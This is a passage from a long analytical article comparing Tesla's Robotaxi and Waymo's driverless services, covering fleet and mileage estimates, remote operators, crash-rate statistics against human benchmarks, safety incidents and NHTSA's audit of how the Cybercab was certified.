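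Of the 558,000 miles, 438,000 were in Austin. Musk said the race with Waymo there "was never a real contest", since Waymo had averaged 406,000 miles a week in the city. But Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo's figure was an average for April to June, while Tesla's was for its best week.

### Eight cars or 1,300

Estimates of the fleet differ by a factor of more than a hundred, largely because they count different things.

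| Date | Cars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10–12 | Cars at the Austin launch |
| January 2026 | 500 | Musk's figure for Austin and the Bay Area |
| May 2026 | About 50 | Austin, from a presentation by city officials |
| 22 September 2026 | 8 | Cars active in Austin over seven days |
| October 2026 | 1,000 | NHTSA's estimate of 2026 Model Y Robotaxis and Cybercabs |
| December 2026 | More than 1,300 | Whole fleet, according to Robotaxi Tracker |

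*Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) gives a count of eight cars, which is too low if Tesla's mileage figures are even roughly right. Tesla's driverless fleet was covering about 250,000 miles a week that month, most of them probably in Austin. The service runs from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to DoNews, so eight cars driving for all 18 hours at an average of 15 mph would cover only about 15,000 miles a week. Robotaxi Tracker, a community project, relies partly on public reports, and a count like that misses any car that nobody has reported.

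By the same arithmetic, driving 558,000 miles in a week in October would have taken at least 295 cars at 270 miles a day. With 1,000 cars, each would have averaged only 80 miles a day, which is low for a taxi. NHTSA's figure is an estimate of how many vehicles a possible defect could affect, so it can include cars Tesla has built but not yet put into service. The working fleet in mid-October was therefore probably between 300 and 1,000 cars.

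### Who watches a car with an empty front seat

At launch, Tesla had people monitoring the rides both in the cars and remotely. According to Electrek, the employee in the passenger seat kept a finger on a switch that could stop the car. Tesla has never published how often these monitors prevented a crash, so the early Robotaxi miles, like customers' supervised miles, can't be used to determine how often the cars would crash without human supervision.

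With nobody in the front seat, Tesla's remote staff are the only human backup. They can steer, brake and accelerate the car, which counts as remote driving rather than remote assistance. Motorhead found five reports to NHTSA of crashes while a remote operator was driving, three of them since 22 January 2026, and blames Tesla for all five. In four cases the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. The fifth report gives no reason for the operator taking control. Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and none describes a remote operator driving at the time.

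As Motorhead accepts, these crashes don't prove that Robotaxis fall short of Level 4, because a person may drive a Level 4 car away once it has stopped safely. A car that pulled over to the side of the road completed its own fallback, but if it stopped in a traffic lane and waited for someone to rescue it, the remote operator was doing part of the fallback that a Level 4 car must do itself.

Remote driving also has its own hazards, because the operator sees the road through cameras, with some delay. If the picture arrives a fifth of a second late, a car moving at 10 mph has travelled another 0.9 metres, which is enough to hit a pole in a tight space. Tesla may still need remote drivers more as Cybercabs join the fleet, because a police officer who finds a Model Y blocking a street could get behind the steering wheel, but a Cybercab doesn't have one. Motorhead includes a video of an Austin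 police officer talking to a Cybercab's remote operator.

### Gaps inside the service area

Tesla publishes a map of each zone, but riders can't always travel between two addresses inside it. A Reuters reporter in Dallas got three rides, and each time the car left him about a 15-minute walk from his downtown destination, which was inside the advertised area. Reporters in Dallas and Houston also found long waits and erratic availability. The Standard reported in July that Tesla often limited the service to outlying parts of the cities where it operated.

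In November a new tracker found that Robotaxi picked up passengers at the door in 69% of its advertised zones across six cities, according to EVwire, a trade news site. The remaining 31% may include streets that Tesla's cars avoid, or places where they can't stop safely. Either limit would be sensible for a driverless car, but the published zones overstate the roads on which Tesla has shown that its software can work alone. A crash rate from outlying streets is also a poor guide to safety in a crowded city centre.

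### Months of filming before the launch

On an earnings call in January 2025, Musk said the Austin cars would use a "generalized AI solution" that did not need "high-precision maps of a locality". He had earlier called Waymo's approach, which relies on detailed mapping of each city, "quite fragile". Former Tesla employees gave Reuters a different account of the preparations.

Two people with direct knowledge said that Tesla filmed the Austin zone for months before the launch, recording traffic lights, road signs and other features. Labellers then marked up the video so that the software could handle difficult situations such as picking up passengers and responding to emergency vehicles. One former employee said Tesla kept the area small so that it could train the software on particular manoeuvres on particular streets.

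Tesla had done something similar for the Cybercab's unveiling at a Los Angeles film studio in October 2024. According to two former labellers, staff drove the prototypes from 6 p.m. until dawn every night for weeks to film the route. Labellers spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and lane lines in that video. At the event, guests watched about 20 cars drive around the studio with nobody inside.

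Musk's claim and the employees' accounts can both be literally true. Waymo's cars carry a detailed map and compare it with their surroundings as they drive. Tesla could have used its Austin video only to train the network, with no such map in the car. Elluswamy repeated in July 2026 that Tesla had shown that safe driving doesn't need lidar, radar or high-definition maps, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. But investors care about maps mainly because local preparation takes time and money. If Tesla has to film and label every new city for months, it loses much of the advantage that Musk promised, whether or not the result counts as a map.

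Intensive local training also makes Austin a poor test of how the software would drive elsewhere. A network trained on hundreds of drives through a difficult junction may handle it well without having learned to handle similar ones in another state.

Four of the former employees thought that safe expansion could take years. Tesla has since expanded faster than that suggests, from one city to six in about 13 months and to eight by December 2026. Its later cities may need less preparation, since some of what a network learns on Austin's streets also applies in Dallas. Tesla could show whether this is so by publishing how many hours of local video it labelled before opening each city and how often its cars crashed there in the first month.

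### The crashes Tesla has reported

Robotaxi had 14 crash reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order in its first eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), and 43 by November 2026, according to Motorhead. The table combines Motorhead's count with the breakdown of the first 17 crashes in *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a blog post by BASENOR, which sells Tesla accessories.

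| Supervision | Period | Crashes | Known injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the car | July 2025 to March 2026 | 17 | One minor injury, and one minor injury with a hospital visit |
| Monitor in the car | Reported since | 2 | None |
| No monitor in the car | May to July 2026 | 9 | At least one crash across these three rows sent someone to hospital |
| No monitor in the car | August 2026 | 9 | |
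| No monitor in the car | September 2026 | 6 | |
| All | | 43 | |

These totals include the five crashes with a remote operator driving. In two of them, Tesla left the remote operator out of the form's field for who was driving and mentioned the operator only in the written description. Tesla also marked the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. Anyone who counted from the form's fields alone would blame the software for some mistakes that a person made.

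Most of the crashes with monitors happened at low speed. In reports covering December 2025 and January 2026, Robotaxis collided with a bus, a heavy truck, a pole and two fixed objects, according to Electrek. In another crash that January, a Model Y hit a fixed object at 9 mph. Some of these crashes were probably the software's fault, since the cars hit stationary objects. BASENOR attributes six of the first 17 contacts wholly or partly to the system, but NHTSA's reports don't assign fault.

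According to Smart Cities Dive, Elluswamy told investors in July that the unsupervised cars had "zero notable incidents" and that in every reported case another vehicle had hit a stationary Tesla. His account could be right for the nine crashes up to July. To check it, outsiders need the written description of each crash, which Tesla withheld for a long time.

EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, Tesla had redacted every Robotaxi crash narrative as "confidential business information", while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published detailed accounts of their crashes. Tesla also amended a report on a July 2025 crash five months later to add that someone had been injured and gone to hospital. Dan O'Dowd, the founder of the Dawn Project, told Fortune (2026) that Tesla was "terrified of the public learning how defective its software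 is". Tesla's competitors publish their accounts despite facing the same commercial reasons a company might have for secrecy. At least some of Tesla's narratives had become readable by November, since Motorhead uses them to describe the remote-driving crashes.

### A crash rate for the driverless cars

Through September 2026, Robotaxis without a monitor had 24 reported crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one crash every 130,000 miles to one every 56,000.

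The earlier service, with monitors, had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. The 95% range is one every 34,000 to 105,000 miles, which overlaps with the range for the driverless cars, so the crash rate did not clearly rise when Tesla removed the monitors. The software may have improved enough to make up for the lack of monitors, or Tesla may have first removed them where the driving was easiest. Monitors with only a stop switch may also have been able to do little about minor collisions, especially when another car hit the Robotaxi from behind.

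Motorhead argues that driverless crashes, which rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September, grew faster than the miles driven. Tesla's announcements suggest that the crash rate fell instead. The fleet had about 18 reported crashes by the time it reached its first million unsupervised miles on 3 September, and about six over the next million, nearly all driven in September. If the rate had stayed the same, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. But Tesla has filed and amended reports late before, so September's count may grow.

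Comparisons with human drivers depend on which crashes one counts. The table uses the driverless cars' rate of one crash every 83,000 miles.

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Robotaxi's crash rate by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes, from NHTSA data | 500,000 | 6 times as high |
| Minor collisions, from Tesla's estimate | 229,000 | Nearly 3 times as high |
| All crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones | 200,000 | 2.4 times as high |

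The first two benchmarks come from Fortune's report and the third from Electrek. The police-reported figure is the least fair to Tesla, because Tesla must report even minor Robotaxi crashes, while human drivers rarely call the police after scraping a pole in a car park. Tesla's estimate for minor collisions also leaves out many scrapes that don't change a car's speed enough to count. The third benchmark is the closest to a fair comparison but also the least certain, because there are no records of unreported crashes.

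All three are national averages, but Robotaxis work in cities, where people crash more often per mile than on highways. If human drivers in Tesla's zones crash twice as often as the national average, the ratio of 2.4 would shrink to 1.2, well within the uncertainty in Tesla's own rate. But the zones' outlying streets may be safer than typical city streets. A careful comparison would need human crash records for the same streets and hours, with the same threshold for counting a crash.

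### Injuries and airbags

Severe crashes are better suited to a comparison because people report most of them, but there are few to count. By the 3/*n* rule, 2 million miles without an event rule out only rates above about 1.5 per million miles. Tesla says that human drivers would have had four airbag crashes in the 3.1 million miles its driverless cars covered by 18 October, or about 1.3 per million. Even a record of no airbag crashes over 2 million miles could therefore not have shown that Robotaxis have fewer of them than human drivers. At 3.1 million miles the limit falls to just under 1 per million, so Tesla's report of no airbag crashes is modest evidence that Robotaxis do have fewer.

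Tesla compared its Robotaxis with human drivers in its first Robotaxi safety report, published on 22 October. According to DoNews, Tesla claimed that its cars had injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla also estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance.

Tesla's claim of no injuries conflicts with Motorhead's count, which includes a driverless crash by the end of September that sent someone to hospital. Tesla may have left out crashes in which a remote operator was driving, or used a stricter definition of injury. If it left out remote-driving crashes, its report measures the software more precisely but understates the risk to passengers, who can also be hurt when a remote operator is driving.

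Tesla's one injury crash in the 2 million miles through September is a good result if its human benchmark is right. At the benchmark rate of nine injury crashes per 3.1 million miles, human drivers would have had about six over that distance, and the chance of one or none would be about 2%. At the RAND study's national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the expected number would be about 1.5, and the chance of one or none would be more than half. Tesla's apparent advantage therefore depends on a benchmark nearly four times the national average. City streets and unreported injuries could justify much of that difference, but people outside Tesla need to check the calculation.

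### Speeding in school zones

NHTSA's only public case specifically about how Robotaxis drive is DP26010, which it opened on 9 October 2026 in response to a defect petition received on 23 September. The petitioner alleges that Model Y Robotaxis and Cybercabs exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA lists one complaint and three social-media reports, with no crashes or injuries. By law, the agency has 120 days to decide on the petition, until around 21 January 2027, but it has missed such deadlines before.

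Three videos can't show how often the cars speed, but the consequences for a child could be serious. Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car in a school zone with a 20 mph limit, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes hard. If it was going 20 mph, it would stop at about the point where the child is standing, but if it was going 30 mph, it would still be doing about 26 mph there.

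School zones are also hard for a car without a local map. The lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, so the car has to read the sign and check the time, or notice the lights. A map that records each zone and its hours would give the software a second source. The driver of a customer's Tesla is responsible for noticing the sign, but Tesla is responsible in a Robotaxi, so missing a school zone would be a defect in the service even if nobody were hurt.

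### Adding owners' cars in 2027

On 21 October 2026 Tesla announced that owners would be able to add their own cars to the fleet it manages from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its existing zones, so owners in other cities would have to wait for Tesla to open a zone there. An owner in Austin might let a Model Y carry passengers during the working day and drive it home in the evening.

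Ordinary Teslas suit this arrangement better than Cybercabs, because the owner can still drive them anywhere. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) scorned Tesla's plan to sell Cybercabs privately, pointing out that buyers wouldn't be able to use the car at all at first. Musk was also cautious about private Cybercabs at the December shareholder meeting, saying that "the taxi life is a hard life" and that he expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of them. Ehsan adds that a large fleet can spread the cost of cleaning and repairs over many cars, while a private owner pays for each bad ride alone. Tesla is adapting service centres in Austin, Dallas, Orlando and Fort Lauderdale to look after its Cybercabs.

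Tesla will probably also have to recover owners' cars remotely when they get stuck, because Musk told the meeting that letting everyone do this would be "dangerous functionality". The number of operators needed depends on how often cars get stuck. If a car averages 15 mph and needs five minutes of remote help every 100 miles, it needs five minutes of help in every 400 minutes of driving. One operator could then look after at most 80 cars, and 10,000 owners' cars on the road at once would need at least 125 operators. If cars needed help only every 1,000 miles, the minimum would be 13. Tesla has not published how often its Robotaxis need help.

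## Waymo's driverless service as the comparison

Waymo's cars cover more miles without a driver in two weeks than Tesla's Robotaxis have covered since their service began. By 24 November 2026 Waymo's cars were driving about 6 million driverless miles a week, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting site that compiles company and press figures. Tesla's Robotaxis had covered 10 million miles in total by 2 December. Waymo also publishes its mileage by city and a list of the crashes behind its safety claims, so outsiders can check how its cars compare with human drivers.

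### Half a million rides a week

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the company gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before, and that by late October it operated in 15 American cities and planned to add 15 more. Weekly paid rides rose from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in late March 2026. Waymo has given no higher figure since, and on 17 November a spokesperson still put the number at "over half a million".

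Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Its cars had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles. Hubbard's possible explanations include a fleet that grew faster than demand and a summer pause in freeway driving that left cars in the wrong places. September was still a record month, with 1.53 million rides in the state.

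Waymo's fleet grew from 3,871 cars in June to 4,488 in November. The company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 and will pay for some of them from a $5 billion loan (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim goal of 8,000 by the end of this year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) now looks out of reach. Waymo also expanded its coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within one week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

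Some conditions still stop the service. Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere in mid-November, and storms in the Bay Area halted its cars there for about two days later that month. None of the five areas in its safety data gets much snow. On 1 September Waymo opened in Denver, which does, so this winter will test the service in snow.

### Three kinds of sensor, a map and a second check

A Waymo car combines cameras, lidar and radar, so it has other sensors to rely on when glare or fog impairs its cameras. NHTSA is investigating how Teslas perform in those conditions. The Waymo car also carries a detailed map that Waymo makes before it opens a service. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input, a kind of memory. If fog hides the lane markings, the map still shows where they are. If a road crew has put up a temporary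 stop sign, the car has to rely on its sensors instead. The drawback is that Waymo must map every city and keep the maps current, though it says AI now does the updating.

Waymo's driving software has moved in the same direction as Tesla's, from many small networks to a few large ones. But Waymo adds a separate safety system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks a path that risks a collision. In a purely end-to-end car, nothing prevents the network from driving through a red light that it has correctly identified. A separate check should catch that error, but it is less useful if the car misinterprets the scene. If the software doesn't detect that a lane is closed, both systems may accept a path down it.

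Another model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. It is too slow to steer the car, so it supplies hints to the faster software.

Waymo opens new areas in stages. In July 2026 it announced that its cars would soon drive without a specialist on board in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas, at first carrying only employees. It opened the first three cities to the public on 1 September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In Dallas and Houston, which took longer, Waymo admitted people from a waiting list in February and everyone else in August, after nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. Freeways come last and need their own driverless tests. When Waymo adapted its system to a new car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it put specialists back on board.

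### Remote staff who advise

Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles. The forum thread *Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo driver* reproduces a passage in which Waymo compares this assistance to phoning a friend. An employee supplies information, but the car remains in control and uses its own sensors to decide what to do.

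Volunteers using Tesla's FSD version 14.3 report one critical intervention every 1,750 miles. This doesn't mean that a Tesla needs less human help than a Waymo, because a Waymo car requests help when its software detects that it is uncertain, while a Tesla driver makes a critical intervention to correct a mistake that the software has not detected.

Requests this rare need few staff on average. At 15 mph, a car takes almost 14 hours to drive the 206 miles between requests. If each request takes an employee one minute, which is a guess, one person could answer requests from about 800 cars. That average understates the staff needed when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for staff to answer a surge of requests.

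Senator Edward Markey objects that some of Waymo's remote assistance staff work overseas. In Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026), he warns that hostile actors could take over their offices and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of cars. The danger is smaller if staff can only advise, as Waymo says, but false advice could still cause harm. Waymo says an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice.

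### How Waymo compares its crashes with human ones

Waymo's safety data hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89% of those miles, and Austin and Atlanta for the rest.

To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage data from the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

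Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Counting vehicles improves the comparison for Tesla too. Its Robotaxis looked six times worse than a benchmark of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which counts crashes. Counting vehicles changes the benchmark to about one every 300,000 miles, and the Robotaxis look less than four times worse.

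The counts in this table follow from the differences and percentages on the hub. The ranges allow only for chance in Waymo's own count.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag fired in Waymo's car | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
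| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance can't explain reductions this large, but the figure for serious injuries is imprecise. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claimed a more than tenfold reduction, and the company now claims a twentyfold one. The current figure is based on only three crashes, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 7 to 90. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time. Three additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

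The human benchmark varies widely by place, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, with Austin at 3.25. Tesla's Robotaxi report implies a human rate of 2.9. That rate is reasonable by Waymo's method, at least if Tesla's streets are as risky as Waymo's, although it looked suspiciously high beside the national average.

Waymo's advantage is greatest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is smallest in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so some of these may involve a Waymo that braked when a human driver would not have.

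### Objections to the benchmark

About half of Waymo's California miles are empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. This difference probably exaggerates the reduction in injuries. It can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes, because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

Critics also dispute the allowance for unreported injuries. Without it, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction shrinks from 82% to 74%. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because its mileage data are annual averages. Its benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison estimates the effect of replacing current traffic, not how a Waymo compares with a careful driver. Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, so no one can calculate their crash rate.

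The reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's help, compared liability claims over 25 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than drivers of all cars. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so the age of human drivers' cars, a major problem for Tesla's statistics, matters less here. Insurers pay liability claims largely according to fault, so the study is also indirect evidence that Waymo causes few crashes.

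Waymo's own researchers led most of the other studies. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human rate of 2.80 (*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*). A later peer-reviewed study covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The advantage has lasted while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold, so early luck is unlikely to explain it. Waymo still has an interest in the result, even with peer review, but anyone can download its crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. Reuters reports that Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret and does not seek peer review.

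### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

At the 2024 American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's distance. With no deaths, Waymo would therefore have just met RAND's standard for matching human drivers. But at least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving a Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him.

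Neither death appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where the driver was blameless. If Waymo's true rate were 1.20, the chance of two or fewer deaths would be about 36%, so the record isn't enough to show that Waymo prevents deaths. Waymo counts deaths among its serious crashes but doesn't report them separately because it considers its mileage too small. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo drives RAND's 275 million miles in less than a year.

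The hub also pools data from every version of the software, so the three serious crashes are little help in judging whether the latest release is better than earlier ones.

### Failures that the crash rates miss

Waymo's worst trouble in 2026 has been on freeways, which its safety comparison leaves out. In spring it stopped freeway driving because its cars had entered construction zones, and it recalled the software. The recall report (NHTSA, 2026) lists changes that help the car recognise construction zones and slow down when it may be in one. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, although Hubbard dates the return to the end of July. The earlier date may refer to driving without passengers.

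In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of incursions into work zones, which it called "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city and days later filed recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, so the June update evidently hadn't solved the problem.

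Austin's school district counted 19 times in autumn 2025 when a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus. Waymo recalled its software that December, but the district reported more violations afterwards, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. That month a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact.

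In March a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* points out that such obstructions rarely appear in the crash reports Waymo draws on. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has since urged all driverless-car developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing emergency crews.

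These failures don't cancel the reduction in injuries, which already accounts for crashes where another vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped unexpectedly. But it doesn't account for collisions between other vehicles that a stopped Waymo contributed to. The failures also show that a low crash rate isn't enough for a driverless service. Careful drivers rarely pass a school bus with flashing lights, but a Waymo with a software flaw may do so repeatedly, and every other car in the fleet has the same flaw.

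### Whether driver assistance can grow into self-driving

In an August 2026 post, Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver is a "false summit", a peak that only looks like the top. A human supervisor cuts dangerous situations short, so engineers never find out what the car would have done next. Waymo argues that only driving without a human reveals those situations, and that a company must build a system for driverless operation from the start. The post doesn't name Tesla, but Electrek, in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, interprets it as a rebuke of Tesla's strategy.

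Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that purely end-to-end systems had not proved safe enough for a service of Waymo's size. Waymo has not published the results behind that statement. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would also favour the company with the longest head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

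Waymo has good grounds for saying that supervised miles can't prove a car is safe without a supervisor. Its claim about engineering is weaker. Waymo itself starts with specialists behind the wheel, and Tesla's cars, using software that grew out of driver assistance, now carry passengers without a supervisor in eight cities. Driver assistance has therefore led to at least a limited driverless service. It is still unclear whether the same approach will work in customers' cars on every road, especially since Tesla trained intensively on Austin's streets before opening there.

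Tesla's case rests partly on cost. It owns its factories and controls its costs, while Waymo has to buy its cars from other manufacturers, as Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* points out. In 2021 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that a Waymo car with its self-driving equipment cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, a model that then started at about $110,000. Waymo says its newer equipment is much cheaper but gives no price.

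If a Waymo costs $110,000, a Cybercab costs $30,000, and each lasts 300,000 miles, the Waymo costs 27 cents more per mile. With passengers on board for 52% of the miles, the difference is 51 cents per paid mile, or about $2.20 on Waymo's average California ride of 4.25 miles. That would matter in a price war, but it is small enough that Waymo could recover it if riders prefer its service or if Tesla needs more remote staff.

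Tesla also argues that one general system will spread faster than one that needs a map of each city, and Musk has promised "hyperexponential" growth. So far, though, mapping hasn't slowed Waymo much. Waymo grew from 11 cities in April to 15 in October, opening three of them on the same day, while Tesla had reached only eight by December. A general system would have its greatest advantage in small towns and on country roads, where neither company runs a service.

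Tesla's third argument is that its system has more driving experience. FSD had driven 8.2 billion supervised miles by February 2026, about 30 times Waymo's driverless total in June. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would have occurred about 82 times in Tesla's miles and about three times in Waymo's. Waymo tries to make up the difference with tens of billions of simulated miles, but their value depends on how realistic the simulation is.

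Other companies' experience weakens the argument that lidar makes a robotaxi expensive. The Chinese internet company Baidu said in 2024 that its lidar-equipped RT6 robotaxi cost about 205,000 yuan ($28,000), close to the price of a Cybercab, although production costs are lower in China. Baidu's Apollo Go service gave 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also use lidar. Amazon's Zoox has carried the public in Las Vegas since September 2025 in a pod without a steering wheel, but it has needed a federal exemption to charge for rides.

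Tesla could answer much of the safety question with data it already has. Human drivers would have about 33 injury crashes over 10 million miles at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, while cars as safe as Waymo's would have about seven. The gap is wide enough that Tesla could show which figure it is closer to by publishing its own count, with a description of each crash. Showing that it beats human drivers on serious injuries would take longer, because Tesla would need about 18 million miles without one. To support its claim of a general system, Tesla would also have to achieve similar results in a city whose streets it had not filmed first.

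Waymo has to show that its record holds beyond the five areas in its data, on freeways and in snow. It also has to show that its service can make money. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on $372 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though that division also includes other businesses.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with no human driver or monitor on board | 10 million, if all were driverless (2 December 2026) | 271.3 million (June 2026) |
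| Driverless miles a week | 558,000 (week to 18 October 2026) | About 6 million (24 November 2026) |
| Injury crashes | At least one in nearly 2 million miles (September 2026) | 183 in 271.3 million miles, 82% below the human benchmark (June 2026) |
| All reported crashes per million miles | 12, all cities (to September 2026) | 6 in California, down from about 10 the quarter before (third quarter of 2026) |
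| Area | Eight cities in Texas and Florida (December 2026) | 15 cities in eight states (October 2026); freeway rides suspended (November 2026) |
| Fleet | More than 1,300 (December 2026) | 4,488 (November 2026) |
| Vehicle cost | Cybercab's price to private buyers: $29,990 plus $299 a month (December 2026) | No more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class (2021); no newer figure |

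## The Cybercab and the American rules for cars without drivers

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, whereas every Waymo has a steering wheel and so can meet federal safety standards in the same way as an ordinary car. On 3 September 2026, the day Cybercabs began carrying passengers commercially in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit query (AQ26002) into how Tesla had certified the car. The outcome could decide whether Tesla may build Cybercabs in large numbers. So far, the reliability of Tesla's software has held the company back more than federal or state rules have.

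### Safety standards for cars with drivers

American law forbids a company to sell a car unless the car meets every applicable federal safety standard and the manufacturer has certified that it does. The manufacturer decides how to establish compliance, and NHTSA may check afterwards. The statute quoted in NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) forbids a company to issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading.

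Some standards set a result, such as the distance in which a car must stop, while others specify equipment, and regulators wrote many of those when every car had a driver. Standard 135, on brakes, limits stopping distances and also requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". A car without a brake pedal would break that rule even if it met the limits on stopping distance.

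A manufacturer whose car can't meet the standards may ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. One ground is that the standards would keep it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that meets them all. An exemption on that ground lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 cars in any 12 months. Zoox has such an exemption for its pod, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. The table lists five of the standards that NHTSA has asked Tesla about.

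| Standard | What it requires | In Zoox's exemption | NHTSA's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101, controls and displays | Controls, warning lights and indicators | No | Update announced |
| 102, transmission | A display of the shift position | No | Change proposed |
| 108, lighting | A turn signal that cancels when the steering wheel turns | Yes | Update announced |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a rear-view image | Yes | Update announced |
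| 135, brakes | A foot control | Yes | Change proposed |

### How Tesla may have certified the Cybercab

Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab meets all applicable standards and did not seek an exemption. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the document that opened the case, estimates that about 1,000 cars are affected. A week later the agency sent 21 requests that Tesla must answer under oath. Tesla has not publicly explained its reasoning, but the requests show which arguments NHTSA expects Tesla to make.

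Tesla could argue that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. NHTSA asks the company to list every passenger car standard it considers inapplicable, including any it sets aside because they were written with human drivers in mind. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects this to be the core of Tesla's defence. In a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA accepted that a self-driving system could count as the "driver" under some standards. But it said the foot brake would need a rule change or an exemption, because software cannot operate a control by foot. That precedent makes Tesla's argument weakest on Standard 135, which covers the foot brake.

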